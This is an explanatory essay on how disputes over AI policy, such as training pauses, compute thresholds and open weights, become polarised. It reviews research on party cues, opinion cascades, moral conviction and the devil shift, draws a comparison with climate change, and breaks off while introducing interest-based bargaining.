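# How disputes over AI policy polarise, and whether bargaining can settle them

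## What is in dispute and what polarisation means

Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about how much to restrain the development of artificial intelligence. Three proposals recur: pausing the training of more capable models, regulating AI by the amount of computing power that goes into it, and restricting the publication of models that anyone could then copy and run. By September 2026 the dispute had reached the top of American politics, and The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* described "increasingly entrenched rival factions". Participants complain that the debate has polarised, but the word covers several different developments. It matters which has taken place, because people who want different things can often trade, but may turn down a trade that would suit both sides if they loathe each other.

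### The three disputes

A developer trains a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the results. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so lawmakers and campaigners often use training compute as a stand-in for capability. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

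A pause is a halt, for a fixed time or indefinitely, to training models beyond some limit. Models already in use would stay in use. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, records rough agreement that in a serious pause, governments would ban models trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported a later version from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. His pause has no end date but exempts narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. Companies could keep selling access to existing models and use the time to make them more secure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants a weaker measure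 that he calls pacing. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* explains that under pacing, capabilities would continue to rise, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

Supporters of a pause argue that nobody yet knows how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers, and that the first serious failure might be impossible to undo. They say a pause would give researchers and legislators more time. Opponents reply that only careful developers would stop, so the lead would pass to China or to the least scrupulous company. They add that chips would keep improving during the pause, and that when it ended developers might advance in one large jump instead of small steps they could test.

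The practical case for regulating by compute is that a regulator can count operations before a model exists, while there is still time to act, and that a threshold affects only the few companies running computations of this size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that take over AI research, includes closer oversight of the data centres involved and ways to pause particular workloads among its options. Critics answer that a count of operations measures expense, which is a poor guide to danger. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, so a threshold that catches the right models this year may miss equally capable models in a few years. Strict enforcement would also require officials to monitor activity on private computers.

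Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published by its developer so that anyone can run and modify the model. Supporters of publication point out that it lets outside researchers examine the model, that small firms and poorer countries need not rent from a handful of suppliers, and that no supplier can later cut them off. Opponents stress that publication is irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards, and if a dangerous use comes to light, the developer cannot see who is doing it or recall the copies.

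In the United States, all three also raise the question of which level of government decides. Preemption means that federal law displaces state laws. A federal floor displaces only weaker state laws, while a ceiling displaces stronger ones too. Companies that dislike meeting fifty sets of rules want preemption, so it can be used in bargaining. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* proposes giving up some state laws in exchange for federal safety rules on frontier models.

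### Facts, interests and values

Two people who disagree about whether governments should pause the training of more capable models may be disagreeing about what would happen. One may think a catastrophe is likely while the other thinks it is remote, or both may think it likely but only one believes a pause would lower the odds. The objections about chips and China are also about what would happen, and a person could hold them while fearing AI as much as campaigners do.

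The same two people may agree on all of that and still disagree about who would lose from a policy. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. Bellamy puts his institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he expects a freeze to give the market to whichever company is ahead when it starts. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most computing power and capital. Both men work for competitors of the leading laboratories, so they have an interest in making this argument. The leading laboratories also have an interest in rules that they can afford to meet. Customers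 have a stake too, and four of them sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development that would hold back the services they subscribe to.

People also rank values differently. On the panel with Hendrycks, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Someone who puts liberty first would reject the ban for that reason, even at levels of danger that would lead others to accept the surveillance. Grace (2026) favours precaution in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calling the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little. A pseudonymous writer on the same online forum, wolajacy (2026), argues for progress in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* and considers never developing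 superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities across the board) worse than a moderate risk to human survival. Researchers who work on AI ethics emphasise fairness. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes their view as being that attention should go to harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software and the exploitation of workers.

Real arguments mix disagreements about facts, interests and values. Grace and wolajacy disagree partly about facts, though their dispute looks like one purely about values. Grace thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go a very long time without restarting it. Wolajacy thinks a pause would probably scare off investors and that restarting would be hard. If either could prove their point, the two would disagree much less. One test is to ask what would change the speaker's position. If new evidence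 would, the disagreement is about facts; if an exemption or compensation would, it is about interests; if none of these would, it is probably about values. The test is rough because people with an interest at stake tend to argue about facts.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to measure how much of the dispute over AI is factual. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind guests' opinions on AI in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and to sort every premise by type. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and identified root disagreements, those that would remain if the pair settled everything else. Across some 7,500 pairs on existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned causes and effects, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present or past facts, and 11.1% values. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine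 learning who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Values made up a larger share of the disagreements about AI companions, about a third, though that sample was small.

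This gives some hope that evidence can settle part of the dispute, but the finding is more limited than the percentages suggest. The study covered podcast guests, not voters or legislators. It also dealt with how large the risks are, while policy choices also depend on what people would give up to reduce them. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% can still disagree about whether it justifies monitoring every large data centre. The study's scheme of premises also had no category for interests, which speakers seldom disclose.

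### Divergence, sorting and dislike

Sociologists and political scientists have measured polarisation for decades, mostly with American survey data. In *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) use the term for how far people disagree, whatever their tone. They also distinguish polarisation as a state, the distance between opinions at one moment, from polarisation as a process, the growth of that distance over time, which a single poll cannot measure.

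In its plainest sense, polarisation is divergence of opinion, in which people move away from the middle and towards opposed poles. Researchers measure the spread of opinion by its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and the clustering by its kurtosis. In the form that DiMaggio and colleagues use, kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and approaches −2 as the population splits into two camps with nobody between them. Two publics can have the same kurtosis but different variances. On a seven-point scale, a public with half its members at 3 and half at 5 has a variance of 1, and one with half at 1 and half at 7 has a variance of 9, yet the kurtosis is −2 in both. A mediator would much prefer the first public, because its two camps are closer together.

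Sorting occurs when people's opinions align more closely with their party or group, which can happen even if overall public opinion doesn't change. Suppose 100 voters are split evenly between two parties, and 60 of them support some rule on AI. At first, each party has 30 supporters of the rule. Later, party A has 50 and party B has 10, so total support is still 60.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
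| Supporters in party A (of 50) | 30 | 50 |
| Supporters in party B (of 50) | 30 | 10 |
| Supporters in all (of 100) | 60 | 60 |
| Variance (support = 1, opposition = 0) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gap between the parties' rates of support | 0 points | 80 points |
| Overlap between the parties' opinions | 100% | 20% |
| Voters whose view one can guess from party alone | 60 | 90 |

The total is unchanged, but a party B legislator who votes for the rule now angers four in five of the party's voters, when the same vote used to please most of them. The figures don't show how this change came about. Perhaps 20 people in each party changed their minds about the rule, or perhaps nobody did, and 20 opponents left A for B while 20 supporters moved from B to A. Only a survey that returns to the same people can distinguish between these explanations.

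Scholars disagree about whether this counts as polarisation. Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, defines polarisation as a property of relations between groups, and by that definition the 100 voters have polarised. DiMaggio and colleagues treat the link between opinion and identity, which they call consolidation, as one of four dimensions, and they expect conflict between groups that are far apart and internally united. Another of their dimensions is how closely a person's opinions on different questions are linked. They imagine a country where everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the side by tossing a coin. Each issue would split the public in half, but no lasting camps could form, because allies on one question would often be opponents on the next. This could happen to some extent in AI policy. A person who distrusts the big laboratories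 might want both a halt to their training runs and open weights, and so would side with different people on each issue.

Affective polarisation is growing dislike and distrust of the other side, however far apart the two sides are on policy. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They also ask how comfortable respondents would be dealing with members of the other party, and whether they think those members are selfish or unintelligent. If party A's voters keep rating their own party at 75 while their rating of party B falls from 50 to 25, the gap doubles, which can happen without anyone changing their views on AI.

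American data show that the three kinds of polarisation can change separately. Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, found no growing divergence in the public as a whole in surveys from 1972 to 2012. But people who identified with a party had come to hold its views more consistently, and their ratings of the other party had dropped sharply while their ratings of their own had not changed. These surveys predate the dispute over AI, so they provide ways to measure polarisation and a reason to keep the measures separate, but no evidence about opinion on AI.

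### Public agreement and activist conflict

A poll can therefore find broad agreement on AI in the same month that campaigners are bitterly divided. Activists are so few that the variance of public opinion barely changes if they move to opposite ends, although they write most of the open letters and give most of the interviews. DiMaggio and colleagues cautioned against inferring the public's views from those of politicians, as retired Senator Warren Rudman had done in 1995 when he assumed that a more partisan Congress reflected the public.

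People who agree that AI should be restricted may also disagree about how. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, demanded restrictions on AI at the same Washington conference. According to TPR, Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and China cut off from American AI technology. A poll asking whether government should do more to restrain AI would record the two as agreeing, but it would be hard to draft a China clause that both accepted. Dislike can also divide people whose policy views match. Mason (2015) describes an American electorate that may agree on many things but "cannot get along", and attributes this to party and ideology having become social identities.

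Specialists in AI policy had begun to worry about the same thing a year earlier. In *Turning a Blind Eye* (October 2025), a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, senior fellow Dean Ball complained that AI policy was "negatively polarizing" into "accelerationist" camps, which want AI built fast with few rules, and "safetyist" camps, which fear catastrophe and want more rules. Negative polarisation means that people settle their views by opposing a group they dislike. Ball thought this made productive compromise impossible. His more practical complaint was that each camp watched only the other's favourite project. Safetyists obsessed over the campaign funds that accelerationists were setting up, accelerationists worried about SB 53, a Californian transparency law that Ball considered fairly harmless, and neither camp watched the defenders of the status quo.

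Ball offered no survey or other measurement, and he had his own argument to make, that people were overlooking several other new AI laws. "Impossible" is also too strong. Leicht, who shares the worry and uses the same two labels, notes that accelerationists eventually shrugged and accepted SB 53. But the complaint is correct that the labels convey little. TPR's guide to the debate sorted the factions of September 2026 under at least six headings, including the populist right and the AI ethicists. That same month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown but, as The Indian Express reported, pointed to his own company's delay of an AI agent over safety concerns. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed deliberate pacing but did not want oversight concentrated in a few companies. Both run businesses with money at stake, and anyone negotiating with either would learn more from these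 details than from the name of a camp.

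## How positions on a policy harden

A position has hardened when its holder would not change it in response to new evidence or trade part of it for something else. Most people have no firm opinion on compute thresholds or open weights when they first hear of them, so hard positions must develop later. Psychologists and political scientists have described six processes that could produce them: party cues, opinion cascades, identity-protective reasoning, group polarisation, moral conviction and the devil shift. Nearly all the research concerns older issues such as welfare, guns and abortion, and some of the best-known results have been hard to replicate.

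### Party cues

A party cue is information about where a party stands on a proposal. A voter who knows little about the proposal learns which party backs it, assumes that people with similar values have judged it by those values, and then interprets the details to fit that judgement.

For *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen showed 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a plan at least as generous as any in existence, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. Others read about a plan at least as harsh as any in existence, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. In the report, either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely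 opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| | Generous plan | Harsh plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals who read that Democrats supported it | 5.22 | 5.70 |
| Liberals who read that Republicans supported it | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives who read that Democrats supported it | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| Conservatives who read that Republicans supported it | 6.13 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a harsh welfare plan if they thought Democrats backed it, and conservatives liked a generous one if they thought Republicans backed it. People who weren't told the parties' positions judged the plans by their content. In a second experiment, on 54 liberals, those who weren't told the parties' positions preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Those who were told that Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one preferred the harsh plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who knew more about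 welfare were influenced by the parties' positions just as much.

Laziness does not explain the effect of party cues. In a third experiment, conservatives who knew the parties' positions reported reading as closely as those who did not, and remembered about as many details. A fourth experiment traced the effect to changes in what people thought the plan would do and in the moral values they associated with it. A disagreement over AI that appears to be about facts may therefore have begun with a cue. Asking people will not reveal this, because students in the first experiment said the plan's details had influenced their opinion more (5.71 out of 7) than the views of typical partisans had (3.25).

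Cohen's samples were small, he picked students with strong loyalties, and his reports described the parties as almost unanimous, which is a clearer signal than voters usually get. But there is also some evidence of party influence from larger settings. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* that Finnish voters' preferences shifted in response to welfare reforms that their own parties had initiated. In two American survey experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) found that support for a hypothetical trade agreement fell when respondents learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

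How closely people follow their party depends on what else they know. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes experiments by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party. Telling them to think harder had no measurable effect. *Policy basis of group sentiments* presents evidence that people also like a social group more when it shares their policy views, so a survey in which party and opinion match does not show that people took their opinions from their party.

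Cohen expected party cues to matter least on issues whose facts and moral meaning are already settled, such as abortion. Few voters know what a compute threshold would do, so party cues could strongly influence their views on it. The parties' own positions may still be open for the same reason. *How new issues become polarized* reports broad bipartisan support for AI policy among state legislators in the early years, before party cues existed.

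### Opinion cascades

Party cues do not explain how a party acquires its position. Ideology is the obvious explanation, but chance may also contribute. In an opinion cascade, people follow the choices they see others make, so a few early choices can determine what thousands of others say. Some followers assume that the early movers know something, while others keep quiet about their doubts to stay in good standing, so the people who come next see only agreement.

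For *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans for two experiments. They randomly assigned participants in each experiment to ten separate "worlds". Participants gave their opinions on up to 20 statements about unfamiliar topics. In eight worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. In the other two, participants learned nothing about earlier answers.

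In the first experiment, the average gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points when people could not see earlier answers. When they could, it was 21 points among weak partisans and 29 among strong ones. On 13 of the 20 statements, however, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. The answers of the first ten people predicted the later split between the parties (a correlation of 0.67) far better than the opinions of people who had seen no earlier answers (0.18).

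One statement, about what the paper calls "robot lawyers", came close to AI policy. In one world, most Democrats agreed with it and most Republicans did not. This is a single item from a time when few voters had used a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about the dispute over frontier models. Still, it illustrates how a question about automation could become partisan without either party having an evident reason for its position.

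The design favoured cascades. The researchers chose topics on which people had weak opinions, coloured the text, and began each question with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". They left out news coverage, lobbying and campaigns, which could push real opinion back towards what each party's supporters would want anyway. The results changed in a second experiment, where participants first had to pick an explanation for their party's view and then predict which party would be likelier to agree, with a chance to win $100. The later split now correlated at only 0.42 with the first ten answers, compared with 0.69 with the opinions of people who had seen no earlier answers. Once people thought about why a party might like a statement, its content mattered more than the luck of the early answers. Cascades are thus most likely on proposals that hardly anyone has thought about, which could include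 an AI bill that a famous politician attacks early.

### Identity-protective reasoning

A person's opinion on a national policy has almost no effect on the policy, but a person whose opinion differs from their group's can lose friends and standing. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people therefore judge evidence partly by whether its conclusion suits their group. They accept welcome findings quickly and look for faults in unwelcome ones. He called this identity-protective cognition. If he is right, people who reason well should disagree more than others when an issue divides their groups, because they are better at finding faults. The rival view is that conflict over science comes from ignorance, in which case better reasoners should agree more.

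Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, compared these predictions in an experiment on 1,111 Americans. Some participants saw a small table of results from a skin cream trial. Among patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Users were therefore less likely to improve than non-users (75% compared with 84%), although someone who looked only at the largest number might think the cream worked. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In some versions the headings were swapped, so the numbers supported the other conclusion.

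Numerate people of all political views did better when the data concerned a skin cream. When the data concerned guns, participants were more likely to answer correctly if the correct answer suited their politics than if it contradicted them. The difference was about 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and about 45 points among the highly numerate.

Others have had trouble replicating this finding. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people did read data in a biased way, but that more numerate people were no more biased. Kahan objected, in comments published by the statistician Gelman (2018), that this study had too few participants, with too little variety in numeracy and ideology, to count as a failed replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans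 on immigration policy. They reported reproducing the effect, but not its surprising part, the greater polarisation among the highly numerate. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper, lists this study among those that did not find the effect, along with *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) by Persson and colleagues. It also cites a 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues that took account of the complaints about earlier replications and still did not find the effect.

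The evidence for the general bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that ability makes it worse. Even the bias may have an explanation other than group loyalty. Someone who has seen ten good studies pointing one way is right to check an eleventh more carefully if it points the other way. Researchers on both sides of AI disputes sometimes dismiss the other side's experts as clever people defending their camp, but Kahan's results are too uncertain to support that accusation.

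### Group polarisation

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking to each other. Most of the arguments they hear favour the side they started on, and some are new to them. They also want the group's approval, so members who find they are less committed than the rest take stronger positions, and those with doubts say less. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *The Paradox of Polarization* (2019) notes that social scientists knew of the tendency long before social media. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought it into the study of politics.

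In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie assembled about sixty Colorado residents in ten groups, five from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and a treaty on global warming. The three reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) that the liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in anonymous statements that members made after the discussion. Disagreement within the groups also shrank, and people from the two cities ended up further apart, with fewer moderates between them.

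The sample was small and the design did not include politically mixed groups for comparison. The political scientist James Fishkin has run many "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings and talks in mixed groups with trained moderators. These polls have not regularly moved participants towards the extremes. The trouble therefore probably comes from discussion among people who already agree, rather than from discussion itself. The staff of an AI company, the members of a campaign to stop it and the readers of a specialist forum all spend much of their time with people who share their views. To show that this has changed what they think, a researcher would have to record their views before and after they joined, because people also join groups they already agree with.

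### Moral conviction

Some people oppose a policy because they expect it to work badly, and others because they think it is morally wrong. Psychologists call an attitude a moral conviction when its holder bases it on right and wrong. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) defines moralisation as the process by which concepts and practices gain moral attributes. Once an attitude has become moral, its holder tends to think that it applies to everyone and that no vote or authority can overrule it. Compromising then means accepting part of what they believe is wrong.

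In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis asked people how far their views on various issues were matters of moral conviction, and separately how strong and important those views were. People with moral convictions wanted more social and physical distance from those who disagreed than people with equally strong nonmoral views did. The researchers also asked small groups to agree on a procedure for settling a disputed issue. Groups whose members disagreed on a moralised issue showed less goodwill and had more difficulty agreeing on a procedure. In three studies reported in *No Compromise* (2017), Timothy Ryan found that people with moralised political attitudes were more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who made them and forgo material gains. This was true of economic issues as well as social ones.

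Most of this research measures convictions that people already have, so some other trait could make people both moralise and refuse to compromise. Convictions also vary in rigidity, and only some become sacred values, which people refuse to trade for any material benefit.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper whose first author is the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, applies these ideas to AI. The researchers found that moral language was about as common in American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 as in those about vaccines and genetically modified food. They also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications of AI. Depending on the application, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said they would still object if the benefits were large, if people used it only a little, or if everyone in some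 other country approved of it. People who objected morally to one application also tended to object to the others. They usually gave practical reasons, so people's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether their objections are practical.

The researchers later invited some participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, to do a task in which using AI would help them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This makes the survey answers more credible, since people acted on them even when it meant giving up useful help. But using a chatbot is a private choice, and someone who would never use one might still accept a law that permits it under conditions. The survey also asked only about moral opposition to AI, though a person who thinks it morally wrong to delay cures for disease may be just as unwilling to bargain over a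 pause in AI development.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who worked on the paper, stresses that moralisers are a minority. He takes a side himself, regarding AI as "normal technology" and its critics as overheated. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a moral objection to AI could be reasonable but questions whether it is. Other polls also suggest that most people have not taken a moral stand. In Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* (2025), 39% of 1,000 respondents called AI neither moral nor immoral, 36% leaned towards immoral and 25% towards moral. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 46.2% of Americans polled disagreed with the view that humanity should not have the power to create AI.

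### The devil shift

The political scientist Paul Sabatier studied what he called advocacy coalitions, which are groups of officials, companies, campaigners and researchers who share basic beliefs about a policy and work together on it for years. He proposed that members of rival coalitions come to see each other as more powerful and more malicious than they are, and called this the devil shift. It begins because people remember defeats better than victories, so their opponents seem to win more often than they do. Each side also thinks its own beliefs are obviously reasonable and attributes the other side's resistance to bad motives. Members then avoid their opponents and raise money against them, which alarms the opponents and gives them reason to do the same.

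Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin tested the idea in *The Devil Shift* (1987) with surveys of people involved in land-use disputes around Lake Tahoe, where environmentalists and developers had been fighting for years. Compared with the rest of the policy community, respondents judged their opponents' motives and conduct more harshly and thought those opponents had more influence. The distortion grew with the distance between the two sides' beliefs.

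This method's weakness is that it uses the average opinion of a policy community as its standard of comparison, and that average may be wrong. Some opponents really are rich, powerful or dishonest. Ball's complaint that each camp in AI policy watches only the other's favourite project sounds like the devil shift, but the campaign funds that worry supporters of regulation do exist, and their size is on record. To show that the fear is exaggerated, one would need evidence that people overestimate how much the funds spend or how many votes they change.

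### Climate change and AI

American opinion on climate change shows how these processes can combine. *A Widening Gap* (2008), by Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, traced the split in Gallup polls. In 1997, about half of each party's supporters said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and about two in five Republicans said so. In a January 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

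The parties' leaders had not always been so far apart. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or impose no commitments on developing countries. That autumn the Clinton administration campaigned for a treaty. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found almost no change in public opinion as a whole, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it. The timing of this sorting suggests that people were taking cues from their parties.

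Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters, rather than following their own leaders, reacted largely against Democratic politicians, who appeared in climate coverage earlier and more often than Republican sceptics did. Later research fits some of the other mechanisms. In a 2012 survey of 1,540 American adults, Kahan and other colleagues found that the people who knew most about science were the most divided over climate risk, though a survey cannot show why. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013) that liberals saw the environment in moral terms more than conservatives did, and that messages about purity and contamination narrowed the gap. In Colorado, the climate treaty was one of the subjects on which discussion drove the liberal and conservative groups apart.

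There is less evidence of a devil shift in the climate debate. Environmentalists blamed oil money and sceptics blamed researchers' desire for grants, but the environmentalists were at least partly right, because oil companies did pay for campaigns against climate policy.

Not every issue follows the same course. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026) measured how closely news-sharing patterns aligned with ideological blocs in a parliamentary system whose media have weak ties to parties. On climate, alignment increased over time. On immigration, it peaked in April 2020 and then fell, while on inequality it was mostly near zero. Sorting came in bursts around particular political events and reversed on some issues.

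AI resembles climate change in several ways. The subject is technical, so most voters must rely on others to judge it. The worst harms lie in the future, and experts are unsure how large they will be. Powerful companies would bear much of the cost of regulation. Opponents of a pause object that it would hand the lead to China, much as the US Senate objected in 1997 that a climate treaty would bind America while exempting its competitors.

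Public concern about AI, though, has converged across the parties. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but the Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The party line is also less clear to voters on AI than on other issues. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as President Trump, a much higher share than on other issues. Republican voters have not simply adopted the administration's enthusiasm, either. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters preferred warnings about AI from Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley to praise for it from the investor Marc Andreessen, although the institute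 campaigns for restrictions and chose the messages.

There are still signs of division. The Annenberg survey also compared the parties' answers on whether Harris or Trump would have done better. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* gives the gap as 65 points on AI regulation, against 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. The gap on AI is smaller but still substantial, although naming the candidates invites a partisan answer. Attitudes to AI companies have changed more. The Washington Times (2026) reports from the Axios Harris poll that Republicans and Democrats thought about equally well of these companies in 2024. Two years later, Republicans thought better of them, and Democrats had almost nothing favourable to say. Americans may be dividing over AI companies before they divide over how dangerous AI is.

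Two other differences between AI and climate could either increase or reduce polarisation. Leading AI researchers disagree among themselves, so a voter on either side can cite real experts, whereas most climate scientists agreed on the basic facts while the public was dividing. The AI industry is also split, and some of the companies that would face restrictions say publicly that the technology is dangerous. This makes it harder to frame the dispute as industry against activists, but the companies' commercial stake gives critics a reason to distrust the warning.

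### Telling the mechanisms apart

Any of the six mechanisms can leave two groups far apart and unwilling to move, but the order in which people move and how they respond to evidence would differ depending on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Who moves first | Does new evidence narrow the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Party cues | Party leaders, then their voters | Clear information helps somewhat; a change of position by leaders helps more |
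| Opinion cascade | A few visible people, whose side may be a matter of chance | Yes, if it arrives early; much less once the parties have taken sides |
| Identity-protective reasoning | People for whom the opinion already marks membership of a group | No; each side accepts the part that suits it |
| Group polarisation | Members of like-minded groups, after discussion | Yes, if it reaches the group from outside and members discuss it |
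| Moral conviction | People who see a wrong, sometimes in defiance of their party | No, if the evidence concerns only costs and benefits |
| Devil shift | Active participants, often after a defeat | Evidence about the policy does little; evidence about the opponents' aims and strength may help |

Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether voters or politicians moved first, if researchers compare the dates of the answers with those of speeches and votes. Two surveys are too few to explain the split over AI companies. It appeared between 2024 and 2026, and Trump returned to office in that period, in January 2025, with a policy of deregulation. Democrats may have turned against the companies because the president embraced them. They may also have disliked what the companies did in those two years, or the president's policy itself. An experiment like Cohen's could help separate these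 explanations by showing voters one proposal, such as a licence for very large training runs, and varying only which party supports it. If voters' support changes with the party, they are responding to party cues. If opponents reject the proposal whichever party backs it, their interests or convictions are the more likely explanation.

Moral conviction and identity-protective reasoning both make opponents of a policy resist evidence, so researchers need other questions to tell them apart. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, offers a model. It asks whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, leaving out considerations such as civilian casualties or what an enemy might do. Someone who objects in principle should give the same answer when those considerations change, while someone protecting an identity should be more flexible when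 a different identity comes to mind. A registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, is testing a similar idea between August and November 2026. It asks some participants to reflect on their economic identity, for example, and then has them divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI.

The gap between two parties can stay the same even when both respond to the evidence. Suppose that 60% of one party and 40% of the other support a pause, and that after a serious accident the figures rise to 75% and 55%. The gap is still 20 points, but support has risen equally in both parties, and a majority of each now wants the pause. A negotiator would face a very different situation if one party rose to 75% and the other fell to 25%, so surveys need to report how each party's support changed as well as the gap between them.

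## How interest-based bargaining works and where it fails

Parties with hardened positions may still be able to make a deal, because a position is different from the interest behind it. A party's position is what it demands, such as a two-year halt to large training runs, and its interest is the reason for the demand, such as gaining time to work out how to control the resulting models. The negotiation scholars Roger Fisher and William Ury based their 1981 handbook *Getting to Yes* on this distinction. They advised negotiators to find out what interests lie behind the positions and look for an arrangement that serves the interests of both sides.

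### Positions, interests and the bargaining range

Their best-known example is the Sinai peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967. When the two countries negotiated at Camp David in 1978, Israel wanted to keep part of it and Egypt wanted all of it back, so no line on the map could satisfy both. But Israel mainly wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border, while Egypt wanted sovereignty over land it had regarded as its own since antiquity. They agreed that Egypt would recover the whole peninsula and keep most of its forces out of large parts of it. The example is slightly oversimplified, since the United States also gave both countries a great deal of aid, and the accords left the status of Jerusalem unresolved.

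Whether a party should accept a deal depends on its fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement. Fisher and Ury called a party's best fallback its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to its fallback.

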